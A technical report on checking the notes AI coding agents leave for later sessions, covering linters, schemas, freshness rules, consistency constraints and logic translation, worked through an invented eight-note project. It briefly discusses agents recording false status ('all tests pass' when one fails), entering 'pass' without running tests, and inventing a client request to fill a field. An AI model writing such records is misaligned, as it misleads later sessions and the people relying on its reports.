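# Checking the records that AI agents keep: structure, consistency and truth

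## What agents write down and what checking it could mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code or documents, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and each new session starts with that window nearly empty. A software project can last weeks or months, so agents write notes for later sessions, such as which command runs the tests, what remains to be done and what the client asked for. In this report, a project record is any file about a project that an agent writes or updates and that later sessions read.

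Later sessions act on these records even where they are wrong, and agents can write more notes than anyone cares to proofread, which is why people are interested in automatic checks. But a program can confirm that a status file has all its fields, or that no two notes in a folder contradict each other, and the notes may still be false.

### The kinds of record

Instruction files are the best-known kind. They are Markdown files (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) that sit in the project's folder under a fixed name and hold build commands, coding conventions and a sketch of the layout. The name depends on the tool. According to *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026), OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md, Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and GitHub Copilot has its own file but also recognises the other two. Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md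 if it finds no CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's documentation. It loads the top-level file at the start of every session, and a file in a subfolder once it starts working on something there.

Agents write a good part of files like CLAUDE.md, though the documentation describes it as a file that people write. Claude Code has a command that generates a first version from the code. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an instruction file whose maintainers ask agents to update it whenever they learn something that future tasks might need.

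Automatic memory files are the agent's own notes. Claude Code sorts them into four types: facts about the user, corrections the user has made, ongoing work and decisions in the project, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker. Each session starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index of these notes, whichever limit comes first, and the agent opens the notes themselves only when it needs them. Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while and then condenses it into memory files in the background, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Copilot stores facts about a project with citations to the code, recalls the relevant ones when a session starts, and deletes facts that go unused for 28 days, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. Anthropic used to encourage people to save notes to CLAUDE.md with a hotkey, but now the agent saves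 what it judges relevant, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

Status notes carry the state of unfinished work from one session to the next. Anthropic's prompting guide recommends keeping a free-text progress.txt and a structured tests.json, and suggests telling a fresh session to review both, along with the history of changes, before it builds anything new. In a sample from an older copy of the guide, the structured file lists each test's identifier, name and status, then gives totals of 200 tests, with 150 passing, 25 failing and 25 not started. Sometimes the note is nearly all the next session has. One Anthropic engineer describes clearing the context window and starting a new agent from a handoff note with the current state and the next steps, which works only if the note contains enough for the new agent to continue the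 work.

Plans record what an agent intends to do. In the same engineer's setup, a planning agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, and two other agents then agreed in writing on what would count as "done" before either wrote code. The planning agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code keeps its plan in a file that lasts only for the current conversation. Short-lived plans like this don't matter here, because no later session reads them.

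Decision logs record the reasons for decisions, which code seldom shows. A sample instruction in OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* asks the agent to update the project page as work progresses, mark closed matters as closed, and write down each decision and why it matters. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives the fullest account of a project that runs on such records. A team at OpenAI built a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex also wrote the documentation, including the first AGENTS.md. The team first put everything into one big instruction file, but it filled up with stale rules, and agents couldn't tell which still applied. The team then cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines that serve as a table of contents and moved the substance into a folder of design documents and plans, with progress and decision logs for the complex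 work.

### How many there are and what is in them

Researchers have mostly counted instruction files, which they also call context files, because these are in public code repositories. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues searched 8,370 repositories in which agents were already contributing and found 2,303 files in 1,925 of them. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, searched a broader population of 36,710 actively maintained software projects and found 9,470 files in about 12% of them (4,463). Treude and Baltes found that 42.7% of those files were AGENTS.md and 30.3% were CLAUDE.md.

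That was in March 2026. By early November, the same research group had found 25,353 files in 10,026 of 40,901 repositories, about a quarter (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026, *AgentTorrent*). Part of the rise may be because the group had added a sixth tool and changed its sampling. But Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found nearly the same share, 26.3%, in a different sample of 22,854 popular repositories. Among the 89 with the most stars, the share was 59.6%.

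Plans are rarer in public and concentrated in relatively few repositories. Baltes and colleagues collected 27,593 planning documents from 417 repositories, an average of about 66 each. These counts include almost no automatic memory, because Claude Code and Codex store it on the user's machine and Copilot stores it in the cloud by default.

In the November data, 23.8% of context files and 36.1% of planning documents entered the project in a commit (a saved set of changes) that credits an AI tool. These shares are only a rough guide to how much agents wrote, because a credit does not show how much of the text the tool wrote, and plenty of AI-assisted work carries no credit.

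The files also keep changing. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 59% to 67% of them, depending on the tool, had changed in more than one commit, and Zarzycki found that maintainers or agents had edited 81.8% of instruction sets after creating them. These edits tend to add more text than they remove. A typical change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was below 15 words for every tool. Files that grow this way are likely to keep sentences that nobody has looked at since they were added.

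As for the contents, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled 332 Claude Code files by hand; 75.0% covered testing, 67.7% the architecture and 62.3% how to build and run the software. Zarzycki went down to single statements, with language models doing the splitting and labelling. In the average repository 52.6% of statements were rules, 29.8% descriptions and 17.6% references such as commands and pointers. (A human reviewer agreed with the models on rule versus description a little over 80% of the time.)

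This split matters for checking because a claim can be true or false by itself, while a rule such as "use two-space indentation" cannot. Many rules also imply a claim, though. For example, "run npm test before committing" is useful only if that command exists and runs the tests.

### Five properties

A record can have any of five properties, and "checking the notes" can refer to each of them.

| Property | Meaning | A note that lacks it |
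|---|---|---|
| Well formed | It has the fields, headings and values that its format requires | Status: "almost", where the format allows only "todo", "in progress" and "done" |
| Referring to things that exist | Every file, function, command or link it names is there | "Deploy with scripts/deploy.sh", after someone deleted the script |
| Consistent | Its claims could all be true together | "The interface is read-only" beside "Customers place orders through the interface" |
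| Current | None of its claims has gone stale, that is, was true when written and no longer is | "The latest release is 2.3", after 2.4 came out |
| True | Its claims match the facts | "The client approved the design", when the client never saw it |

These properties are more independent than one might expect. A badly formatted note can be true, and so can a note that names a missing file, such as "we deleted src/old_login.py". A claim that was never true cannot go stale, so a test that looks only for outdated notes will miss it. Treude and Baltes use "context rot" for the gradual drift between an instruction file and the project it describes, which is a loss of currency and only one of the ways a record can be false.

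They also require different evidence. A program can check form and consistency from the records alone, though it needs the format to check form. To check whether a file or command exists, it has to look at the project. To check currency, it needs the project's current state and often its history. Truth may depend on something that no file contains, such as what a client said on the phone.

A program can test consistency using only the records, which makes it an attractive check, but consistent records can still be false. A set of claims is consistent if at least one possible situation would make all of them true. The whole set is true only if the actual situation does so. For example, "the service runs on Linux", "it has two maintainers" and "releases go out on Fridays" are consistent because all three could be true at once. If the service actually runs on Windows, has five maintainers and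 is released on Tuesdays, all three are false.

Claims contradict each other when no possible situation makes them all true, so at least one of them must be false. A checker that has understood the claims correctly can prove this without access to the project, but the contradiction doesn't show which claim is false. A contradiction among *n* claims rules out only one of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, the one in which all are true. Suppose one note lists task 20 as done and another lists it as in progress. The first may be false, or the second, or both if the team dropped the task last week. An agent that reads both notes can't tell which is false either, and according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions.

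### Eight notes

A made-up project serves as the test case throughout. Agents are building a web service for a client, and over several sessions they have left eight notes in different records. The right-hand column gives the facts, which agents in a later session would not already have.

| Note | Where | What the agent wrote | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Instruction file | Run the tests with "make test". | The command is now "make check". |
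| N2 | Memory file | Login code is in src/auth/session.py. | The file exists, but the login code has moved. |
| N3 | Status note | Task 14 is done and all tests pass. | One test fails. |
| N4 | Plan | Task 14 is in progress. | True. |
| N5 | Status note | The release script passed verification. | The script's signature comes from key K1. |
| N6 | Decision log | Revoked key K1. | True. |
| N7 | Decision log | The queue uses Postgres because Redis lost messages in a load test. | True. |
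| N8 | Memory file | The client wants retries to stop after three attempts. | The client never said so. |

(Postgres and Redis are two systems for storing data; the queue holds jobs waiting their turn.) N4, N6 and N7 are true, and a good checker should accept them. N1 and N2 are out of date, N3 is false, and N8 was already false when an agent wrote it. N5 correctly records that the verification took place, but a later session will read it as "this script is safe to release", and nobody can rely on that once K1 is no longer valid. N5 therefore counts as faulty here, which makes five faulty notes out of eight. Each later section on a kind of check reports which of these notes that check catches.

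Precision is the share of a checker's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of the faults that it finds. If a checker raises alarms on N1, N3 and N7, two of its three alarms are right, so its precision is 67%. It has found two of the five faulty notes, so its recall is 40%. Neither measure is enough alone. A checker that flags only N1 has perfect precision but a recall of 20%, and one that flags all eight notes has perfect recall but raises three false alarms.

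Precision also depends on how common faults are, and this small example has unusually many. Suppose a real set of records holds 1,000 claims, 20 of them false. A checker catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 true ones, which is 49. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 16 out of 65, or about 25%, so about three in four of its alarms are false.

Recall is the harder of the two to measure because it requires a full list of the faults. Baltes and colleagues faced a similar problem when evaluating their software for detecting agent files. Several earlier surveys had estimated precision from samples, and in one of them the researchers stated that "absolute recall is unknown". To estimate recall, Baltes and colleagues had AI agents review the complete file lists of 100 repositories. The agents found 386 configuration files and folders; the software had found 383. For a set of notes,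 the equivalent would be a verdict on every claim, including claims like N8 that nothing in the project can settle.

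## Checking the form of a record

A structural check tests the form of a record and ignores what its sentences mean, much as a web form can reject a phone number with a missing digit without checking whose number it is. A program that reads files and reports where they break a set of rules is called a linter, and many linters now exist for agents' notes.

### Step by step

The program first parses the file, splitting the text into parts that it can look up. Many records start with a block of "field: value" lines called frontmatter, followed by ordinary Markdown. If the agent left a bracket open in that block, the check may have to stop there, because the program can't find where one field ends and the next begins.

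The program next checks that the required parts are present, such as a title and a date in the frontmatter or a heading called "Testing" in the text below it. It then compares values with an allowed list. Claude Code has four types of memory note, for example, so a linter can reject a note of type "misc".

The program collects every link from one record to another and checks that the target exists. The same list shows which pages have no links to them. These pages are called orphans, and an agent that starts at the index and follows links will never reach them. Nous Research's *Llm Wiki*, a set of instructions for an agent that keeps a folder of linked notes, ranks broken links as the most serious finding and orphans next. The orphan test misses a pair of pages whose only incoming links come from each other, even though no path leads to them from the index. *context-lint* (2026), on pkg.go.dev,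 avoids this problem by following links from one entry file, such as AGENTS.md, and reporting any required document that it can't reach.

Size matters because Claude Code loads its memory index only up to a limit. Claude Code checks the file against that limit each time Claude writes to it, according to Claude Code's *How Claude remembers your project*. If the file is too long, the write still succeeds, but Claude gets an error with an instruction to rewrite the index.

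Finally, the program can easily check that a note has a date stamp in the right format, but it is much harder to tell from the date whether the note is still correct.

### A schema for two notes

A schema is a written set of such rules. The table shows a small schema for notes about tasks, with N3 and N4 from the made-up project rewritten to fit it.

| Field | Rule | N3 | N4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| id | Required; "N" and a number | N3 | N4 |
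| kind | Required; "status" or "plan" | status | plan |
| task | Required; a whole number | 14 | 14 |
| state | Required; "todo", "in progress" or "done" | done | in progress |
| tests | Required if the state is "done"; "pass" or "fail" | pass | (none) |
| updated | Required; a date, year first | 2026-11-30 | 2026-11-27 |

Both notes pass the check, but N3 is false because one test fails. The checker only compared the word "pass" with a list of two allowed words, without running the tests, so it would also have accepted "fail". It would have rejected a true note such as "state: nearly done, one test fails". It also checks one note at a time, so it accepts N3 and N4 together even though task 14 can't be both done and in progress. A rule that compares the two notes could detect this.

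A schema can also require evidence. gzkit's *gz validate* gives the example of a note that reads "Implementation complete; all checks green." The note cites no receipt (the identifier of a recorded run), so the tool rejects it for important work and only gives a warning for minor work. This rule would stop N3, which cites no receipt either, but it would also stop a true note with the same wording.

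### Dates and freshness

The OpenAI team whose agents wrote a million-line product uses linters on its documentation too. Lopopolo reports that these linters, along with continuous-integration jobs (checks that run automatically when the project changes), test whether the documentation is up to date, cross-linked and correctly structured. The team complained, among other things, that programs couldn't easily check its single big instruction file for these properties. The steps above are enough to check the cross-links and structure. Lopopolo doesn't explain how the jobs decide whether a document is up to date. A separate agent looks for documents that no longer match the code.

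The simplest thing a program can measure is when someone last wrote the file. Claude Code adds a "modified" time whenever Claude writes a memory file that has frontmatter. Its documentation describes this as showing "how current the fact is", but the time shows only when Claude last wrote the file. If Claude corrects a spelling mistake today in a note about a client's deadline, the note will carry today's date even if the client moved the deadline last month.

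Another measure is how much the project has changed since anyone last edited the instruction file. *ctxharness* (2026), on ecosyste.ms, counts the commits since that edit, and by default warns above 30 and fails above 100. The OpenAI team merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes in five months, about ten a day, so at that pace a file would fail after about ten days even if every sentence in it were still true. Adding a blank line to the file would reset the count to zero.

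It makes more sense to compare a record with the thing it describes. The Nous Research instructions flag a page if its date is more than 90 days older than the newest source about the same subjects. In a software project, a similar rule would flag a note if the file it describes has changed since the agent wrote the note. This rule would flag N2, because moving the login code out of src/auth/session.py changed that file. It would also flag N1 if someone had set it to watch the file that defines "make test".

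Both flags would be correct, but the rule would also flag N2 if someone had only fixed a typo in session.py. The rule only identifies notes to reread, and someone still has to check whether they are wrong. It would miss N5, because the key's status changed but nobody edited the release script. It would also miss N8, which was false from the start and has no file to watch.

The schema and the link tests catch none of the five faulty notes. With the freshness rule added, the checks catch at most two.

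### The sample output of agents-lint

agents-lint is a free linter for instruction files and Claude Code's memory files. Its home page, *Your AGENTS.md is probably lying*, prints a sample of its output, and its manual, reproduced on the *agents-lint* page of Pkg Stats, prints a slightly different one. The table sorts the findings from both samples into form and reference. A finding about reference means that the linter compared the record with the project itself.

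| Finding | Sample | Form or reference | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md has no testing section | Home page | Form | A heading is missing |
| The memory index links to a note that is gone | Both | Form | The link runs from one record to another |
| AGENTS.md mentions "./src/payments" and CLAUDE.md doesn't | Both | Form | The linter compares the text of two records; the folder may or may not exist |
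| The path "./src/services/auth" does not exist | Manual | Reference | The linter looked for the folder in the project |
| CLAUDE.md mentions NgModules, an outdated part of the Angular web framework | Manual | Reference, loosely | The linter compares the text with a list of old patterns for the framework that the project uses |

Both samples also include an AGENTS.md with no issues. All three findings on the home page are therefore about form, despite its title, and none involves a false statement about the software. The tool can also check things this sample doesn't show, such as whether the npm scripts (named commands in JavaScript projects) that a file mentions exist.

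agents-lint also gives each file a score out of 100, taking off 15 points for an error, 7 for a warning and 2 for a remark. The samples don't follow these weights. In the manual's sample, CLAUDE.md has one error and one warning, which should leave 78 points, but it gets 42. A bigger problem is what the score is supposed to mean. A file with 90 points or more gets an A, which the home page explains as "Fresh and accurate". A memory file containing N8 could get an A if it had the right fields and a working link from the index, although the client never asked for what it records.

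### What other validators test

agnix covers more tools than agents-lint. An early list of its rules, agent-sh's *Rules Reference*, has 157, and the *agnix* page on PyPI gives 454 for version 0.52.1. Many of the rules in the early list are the steps described above, applied to one tool's files after another: missing frontmatter, missing fields, invalid values, broken links, files that are too long. Some are about wording, such as "Generic Instruction" and "Weak Constraint Language".

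Skills are folders of instructions for a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires each skill to have a name of at most 64 characters that matches the name of its folder, and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The official validator checks the frontmatter and the naming rules. The instructions themselves can have any format, so a skill with wrong instructions passes if its name and description are valid.

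Validators for specifications, the documents that describe what software should do, check the text a little more closely. In OpenSpec, each proposed change to the software has its own folder with a proposal, requirements, a design and a list of tasks. The "validate" command reports an error if a new requirement has no scenario, which is a concrete example of the expected behaviour. Some gaps produce only a warning. In the sample output in OpenSpec's *CLI Reference*, the design file lacks its "Technical Approach" section, but the change still counts as valid.

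OpenSpec measures progress on tasks by counting ticked boxes, so task 14 counts as finished once an agent ticks its box, whether or not the work is done. The command that archives a finished change warns about empty boxes but can go ahead anyway. OpenSpec's *Reviewing a Change* describes a separate step in which an agent reads the code and compares it with the documents.

In some formats, a record can pass validation by meeting very few requirements. Google's Open Knowledge Format, a convention for notes that agents share, requires only frontmatter that a program can parse and a "type" that isn't empty, according to OpenKnowledge's *Supporting the Open Knowledge Format*. The type can be any text. heise online's *Open Knowledge Format* reports that Google kept the requirements minimal so that different tools can read and write the same notes. okf-schema, a stricter validator for the same format,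 can reject notes that meet Google's rules.

According to its documentation, *spec validate*, another checker for specifications, confirms only that a document has a sound structure and doesn't contradict itself, so a pass doesn't guarantee that the specification is correct.

### Why form is still worth checking

Programs can only use claims that they can find. If an agent writes its OpenSpec tasks as plain bullets instead of checkboxes, OpenSpec counts zero tasks and reports that there is no work to do, even if every task on the list is correct. The validator warns about this. In *LLM Wiki* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly suggests starting every log entry with the date and type of action in the same format, so that a one-line search command can pull out the last five entries.

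Structure also provides the identifiers and dates that other checks need. Because N3 has an identifier in the table above, a later note can record that it replaces N3. Both notes also have a task number and a date, so a program can work out that they are about the same task and which one came later.

Checks of form also need no language model and give the same result every time, so a team can run them on every change and block any change that fails. agents-lint's home page recommends a weekly run as well, because the code can change while the instruction file stays the same.

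### Filling in a required field

An agent can satisfy a required field without adding any information, and sometimes the linter does this for it. If a file lacks a section, agents-lint's fix mode offers to append one from a template. The automatic fix in Bernstein's *spec quality gate* adds missing headings and rewrites leftover "TODO" markers. Neither fix supplies the information that belongs under the heading.

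The other rules are about as easy to meet. Agent Skills gives "Helps with PDFs." as an example of a poor description, though it is well within the limits. ralph-starter, a tool that scores specifications out of 100, gives 25 points if words like "MUST" or "SHALL" appear. One commenter on Karpathy's page had a program create hub pages with links to existing notes, which cut the share of orphans among about 7,500 notes from about 31% to 19% in one run. The links make the notes easier to find, but the program didn't change the notes, so any false claims in them remain.

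Invented content is worse, because a later session can't distinguish it from real content, and a badly designed schema can encourage it. In the schema above, a note with the state "done" must have either "pass" or "fail" under "tests". An agent that finished the work but never ran the tests has no true value to enter, and the check will accept "pass". Allowing "not run" as a third value would fix that. Similarly, if the format requires a "requested by" field for the retry limit in N8 and doesn't allow "unknown", an agent that can't remember where the limit came from may well enter "the client".

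## Consistency rules over structured claims

The linter in the previous section accepted N3 and N4 together because it checked one note at a time. Both notes are about task 14, so a program can compare them if it reduces each one to a pair of task and state. N3 becomes (14, done) and N4 becomes (14, in progress). If each task may have only one state, the two pairs clash. The program can detect this by finding two pairs with the same task number and different states, without knowing what "done" means.

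Database designers call this rule a functional dependency and write it as task → state. As Wijsen, in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*, defines it, a table satisfies X → Y if any two rows that agree on X also agree on Y. For any rows *r* and *s* in the table of notes:

if r.task = s.task, then r.state = s.state

A program tests the rule by grouping the rows by task and reporting every group with more than one state. This takes a single pass through the table, so it is fast even for thousands of notes.

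A functional dependency is one type of integrity constraint, a condition that the data in a database must meet. Another type, the denial constraint, forbids certain combinations of rows. For example, it could forbid one row from recording that a release script passed verification with a key if another row records that the key was revoked. That constraint would connect N5 with N6 only if the agent that wrote N5 had recorded which key signed the script.

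Even "one state per task" can raise false alarms. N4 dates from 27 November and N3 from 30 November, and it is normal for a task to move from "in progress" to "done" in three days. If agents keep their old notes, the rule will raise an alarm almost every time someone finishes a task. Adding the date to the left side, as in (task, date) → state, stops those alarms, but then the rule no longer catches the conflict between N3 and N4 either. It makes more sense to apply the rule only to notes that later sessions will read as current, so the records need a way to mark the others as replaced. Here, the status note and the plan both count as current, so the alarm is justified.

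The rule raises one alarm on the eight notes, about the pair N3 and N4. N3 is false and N4 is true, so if both notes count as flagged, the precision is 50% and the recall is 20%. The other four faulty notes don't contradict anything in the records.

### Rule checkers for expert systems

Programmers ran checks like this in the early 1980s on expert systems, programs that give advice by applying if-then rules drawn from a human specialist. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* traces the practice to a rule checker that a Stanford group built in 1982 for ONCOCIN, a system that advised physicians on cancer patients in experimental treatment programmes.

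Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explain how the checker worked in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*. Each ONCOCIN rule set one value, such as the dose of a drug, under certain conditions. The checker collected all the rules that set the same value in the same context, made a table of every combination of their conditions, and worked out which rules applied to each combination.

The same method works on the rules in agents' instruction files, since two rules can require incompatible actions in the same situation. Suppose the instruction files of the made-up project contain four rules about when to merge a change (add it to the main copy of the code):

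- R1: If the tests pass, merge the change.
- R2: If the tests pass and the change doesn't touch the login code, merge it.
- R3: If the change touches the login code, ask the client before merging.
- R4: The same as R2, in a different file.

There are two yes-or-no conditions, so the table has four rows.

| Tests pass? | Touches login code? | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | R1 (merge), R3 (ask) | Conflict |
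| Yes | No | R1, R2, R4 (all merge) | R2 and R4 are redundant, and R1 subsumes both |
| No | Yes | R3 (ask) | None |
| No | No | None | Missing rule |

R1 and R3 conflict because an agent can't both merge a login change immediately and ask the client first. R2 and R4 are redundant because they apply in the same situations and have the same result. R1 subsumes them because it has the same result under fewer conditions, so it covers every case they cover. The last row has no rule, so an agent with a failing change to some other part of the code gets no guidance.

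Of these findings, Suwa and colleagues consider only conflicts to be certain errors. Redundant rules may do no harm until someone edits R2 but not R4. A missing rule may be for a combination that can't occur, such as a pregnant man.

Whether two rules conflict also depends on how the system applies them. ONCOCIN had default rules, which it tried only after all the normal rules had failed. In one published example, two rules gave different doses of the same drug for the same situation, and the checker correctly reported no conflict because one was a default. The maintainers of the made-up project may have meant R1 as the default and R3 as an exception, but a checker can't determine that from the rules' wording.

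The table also doubles in size with every yes-or-no condition, so twenty conditions would need more than a million rows.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker while they were building ONCOCIN. It suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and it found conflicts and redundancies that generally arose because a rule had the wrong context. Suwa and colleagues don't say how many errors it found.

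Later tools checked longer chains of rules. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues built CHECK for Lockheed's expert systems (*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, 1987). It also detected rules that lead back to themselves and conclusions that no rule can reach. KB-Reducer computed which sets of inputs lead to each conclusion, through any number of steps.

Preece gives an example in which one rule makes every teaching assistant a member of staff and another makes every enrolled teaching assistant a student. Neither rule mentions the other's conclusion, so they clash for an enrolled teaching assistant only if the specialists have ruled out being both staff and student.

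Someone has to specify that "staff" and "student" are incompatible before the checker can detect the conflict. According to Preece, a later Lockheed tool called EVA could detect a clash between "male" and "not male", but without such help it could not detect one between "male" and "pregnant". In the project records, the functional dependency provides this information about "done" and "in progress". Without it, a checker would treat them as unrelated words.

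### When a field is missing

The schema in the previous section requires a test result for every task marked "done". Suppose the agent that wrote N3 had left out the "tests" field. A program can interpret the gap in two ways. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the records is false, so task 14 has no test result and the note breaks the rule. Under the open-world assumption, anything missing from the records is unknown, so task 14 may have a test result that nobody wrote down.

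Two standards for web data treat missing values differently. OWL is a language for describing concepts and the relations between them, and programs called reasoners use it to infer new facts. SHACL is a language for listing the conditions that data must meet. If N3 had no test result, an OWL reasoner would infer that task 14 has some unrecorded result and report no problem, while a SHACL validator would report a missing value.

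*Inconsistency-Tolerant Semantics Based on (Preferred) Repairs* (Bourgaux, 2025) illustrates the difference between databases and knowledge bases with data that contain P(c) and a rule that every P is also a Q. Under the closed-world view of databases, the data break the rule because Q(c) is missing. Under the open-world view of knowledge bases, the data are consistent, and Q(c) follows from P(c) and the rule.

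OWL and SHACL also differ on "one state per task". OWL doesn't assume that two names refer to different things. In Bourgaux's example, the records give a student the first names "Ana" and "Ann", and a rule allows only one first name. The data can still be consistent if the two names stand for the same thing. Similarly, if "done" and "in progress" are named items rather than text, an OWL reasoner given N3 and N4 would infer that they are the same state, unless someone has declared them different. A SHACL validator would count two states and report an error.

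The closed-world reading is the useful one for fields that an agent has to fill in. It would be a mistake for most memory files, because a project can use Redis even if no note mentions it.

### What a complete check costs

A functional dependency takes little compute to check, partly because two claims are always enough to violate it. Other contradictions need three or more claims. For example, "the service uses Redis", "no part of the service except the queue uses Redis" and "the queue doesn't use Redis" can't all be true, though any two of them can. A program that compares claims two at a time will miss this contradiction. Checking every group of three takes much more work, because a thousand claims make about 500,000 pairs but 166 million groups of three.

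In propositional logic, claims consist of yes-or-no statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". The obvious way to check a set of claims for consistency is to try every combination of true and false for the statements, but 40 statements have about a trillion combinations. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved it quickly in every case would also give a quick method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

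Ginsberg's *Knowledge-Base Reduction* acknowledges that any tool guaranteed to find all contradictions must be intractable in the worst case. But it reports that KB-Reducer, which gives this guarantee for propositional rules, was practical on fairly complex real systems.

First-order logic adds "every", "some" and relations between things, as in "every release script has a signature from some valid key". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always decide correctly whether a statement in this logic follows from others, and the same is true of consistency. A program can search for a proof that the claims contradict each other. It will eventually find one if one exists, but if the claims are consistent, the search may never end. Practical tools avoid this by restricting what people can write. OWL, for example, limits how rules can combine relations so that a reasoner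 always finishes.

### Using records that contradict each other

A contradiction has an odd effect in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, because every statement follows from it. Take N3 and N4, with the rule that a task in progress isn't done:

1. Task 14 is done (from N3).
2. Therefore, task 14 is done or the client wants retries to stop after three attempts. (An "or" statement is true if either part is.)
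3. Task 14 is not done (from N4).
4. Therefore, the client wants retries to stop after three attempts.

The conclusion, N8, is false, and the same argument would work equally well for its opposite. A reasoner that follows classical logic is therefore useless once its records contain a single contradiction, even about something unimportant.

One solution is to change the logic. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) describes a system built on relevance logic, which rejects the last step of the argument above, so a contradiction doesn't imply every claim.

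Database researchers usually keep the logic and change how they answer questions. A repair is a consistent version of the database that differs from the original as little as possible. An answer is consistent if it holds in every repair. In Wijsen's example, supplier S2 has status 10 in one row and 15 in another, although each supplier number should appear only once. Deleting either row gives a repair. "S2 has status 10" holds in only one of the two repairs, so it isn't a consistent answer. But supplier S1 has status 20, so "S2 has a lower status than S1" holds in both.

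The notes about task 14 also have two repairs, one without N3 and one without N4. The question "Is task 14 done?" has no consistent answer, because the answer differs between the repairs. The consistent answer to "Has anyone started task 14?" is yes, because both "done" and "in progress" imply it. An agent can therefore still use the part of the records that doesn't depend on the dispute.

Thirty tasks with two states each would have more than a billion repairs, but a program doesn't always need to build them. To answer "has anyone started task 14?", it only needs to check that the table has at least one row for task 14 and that every such row has the state "done" or "in progress".

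Some questions have no such shortcut. Hannula (2026) notes in *Getting to the Root* that a question combining only two tables can be coNP-hard, about as hard as the consistency problem above. For one large family of questions, researchers have worked out which ones a single ordinary database query can answer, which are somewhat harder but still fast to answer, and which are intractable. Hannula shows that even questions in the easiest group become intractable if they can grow along with the data, unless their structure meets certain limits.

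Consistent answers can still be false. N8 contradicts nothing, so no repair removes it, and the question "Does the client want retries to stop after three attempts?" gets the consistent answer "yes".

### Turning a sentence into a claim that a program can compare

The notes so far have had a task number and a state in separate fields, but agents mostly write prose. A program has to turn a sentence into structured claims before it can apply these rules. N7 illustrates the steps: "The queue uses Postgres because Redis lost messages in a load test."

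The first step is to extract the claims, which many systems write as triples of subject, relation and object. N7 should give (queue, uses, Postgres) and (Redis, lost, messages). According to *KGCQual* (2026), extraction systems commonly omit things that the text names, merge separate phrases into one, and reduce several verbs to a single relation.

If a system omits "in a load test", the second triple looks like a report that Redis lost the client's messages in the live service. A simple triple also has no place for "because", which connects two claims. Yet a decision log is mainly supposed to preserve the reason for the choice.

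The program then has to match names for the same thing. Other notes may use "job queue" or "PostgreSQL", or refer to the queue by its file name. If the program doesn't connect these names, it will miss contradictions between the notes. If it matches names too loosely, for example by merging the job queue with a queue of support tickets, it will report contradictions that don't exist.

The last step is to translate the notes into a form the rules apply to, which requires choosing a vocabulary. Suppose another note reads "The queue runs on Redis". The table shows three reasonable ways to translate the two notes.

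| Translation of N7 | Translation of the other note | Can a program find the clash? |
|---|---|---|
| uses(queue, Postgres) | uses(queue, Redis) | No, because a queue can use several things |
| stores_jobs_in(queue, Postgres) | stores_jobs_in(queue, Redis) | Yes, with the rule that a queue stores its jobs in one system |
| has_postgres_queue(service) | has_redis_queue(service) | Only if someone declares the two incompatible |

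None of these translations is wrong. Similarly, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that "every student passed some exam" has at least three correct versions in first-order logic. One of them doesn't represent exams as separate things, so it can't express which exam a student passed. The paper surveys research on using language models to translate text into this logic, and reports finding no work that directly evaluates the choice of vocabulary and no reliable method for matching symbols between two vocabularies.

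### How often the translation is wrong

Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, tested only the translation step. They gave each model a sentence, the symbols to use and the meaning of each symbol. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, then checked whether the model's formula was equivalent to the reference answer. One set of sentences came from exercises in a logic textbook, and the other from short stories that experts had translated into logic.

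| Model | Textbook exercises (159 sentences) | Short stories (1,565 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 73% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 74% |

These figures understate what models can do. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the models are old and were small even for their time. The researchers also examined 302 story sentences that both OpenAI models had failed in every run, and found that the reference answer was wrong for 93 of them. The 2026 survey concludes that leading reasoning models do well on this step.

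But the test also left out the harder part, because it gave the models a vocabulary list, which no one has prepared for a folder of notes.

Translation errors also compound, because a contradiction involves at least two claims. If a system translates 80% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it gets both claims in a contradicting pair right only 64% of the time. At 94% accuracy, this rises to 88%. A wrong translation can also create a contradiction that isn't in the notes.

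Models vary widely in how accurately they extract triples. In *Automated Knowledge Graph Construction using Large Language Models and Sentence Complexity Modelling* (2025), human annotators checked whether 14 models had extracted the relations from a small sample of simple sentences. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 99%, with a median of 38%. Model size didn't reliably predict accuracy. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) scored 98%, while one with 70 billion scored 41%. A team therefore can't assume that its own model extracts triples accurately, even from simple sentences.

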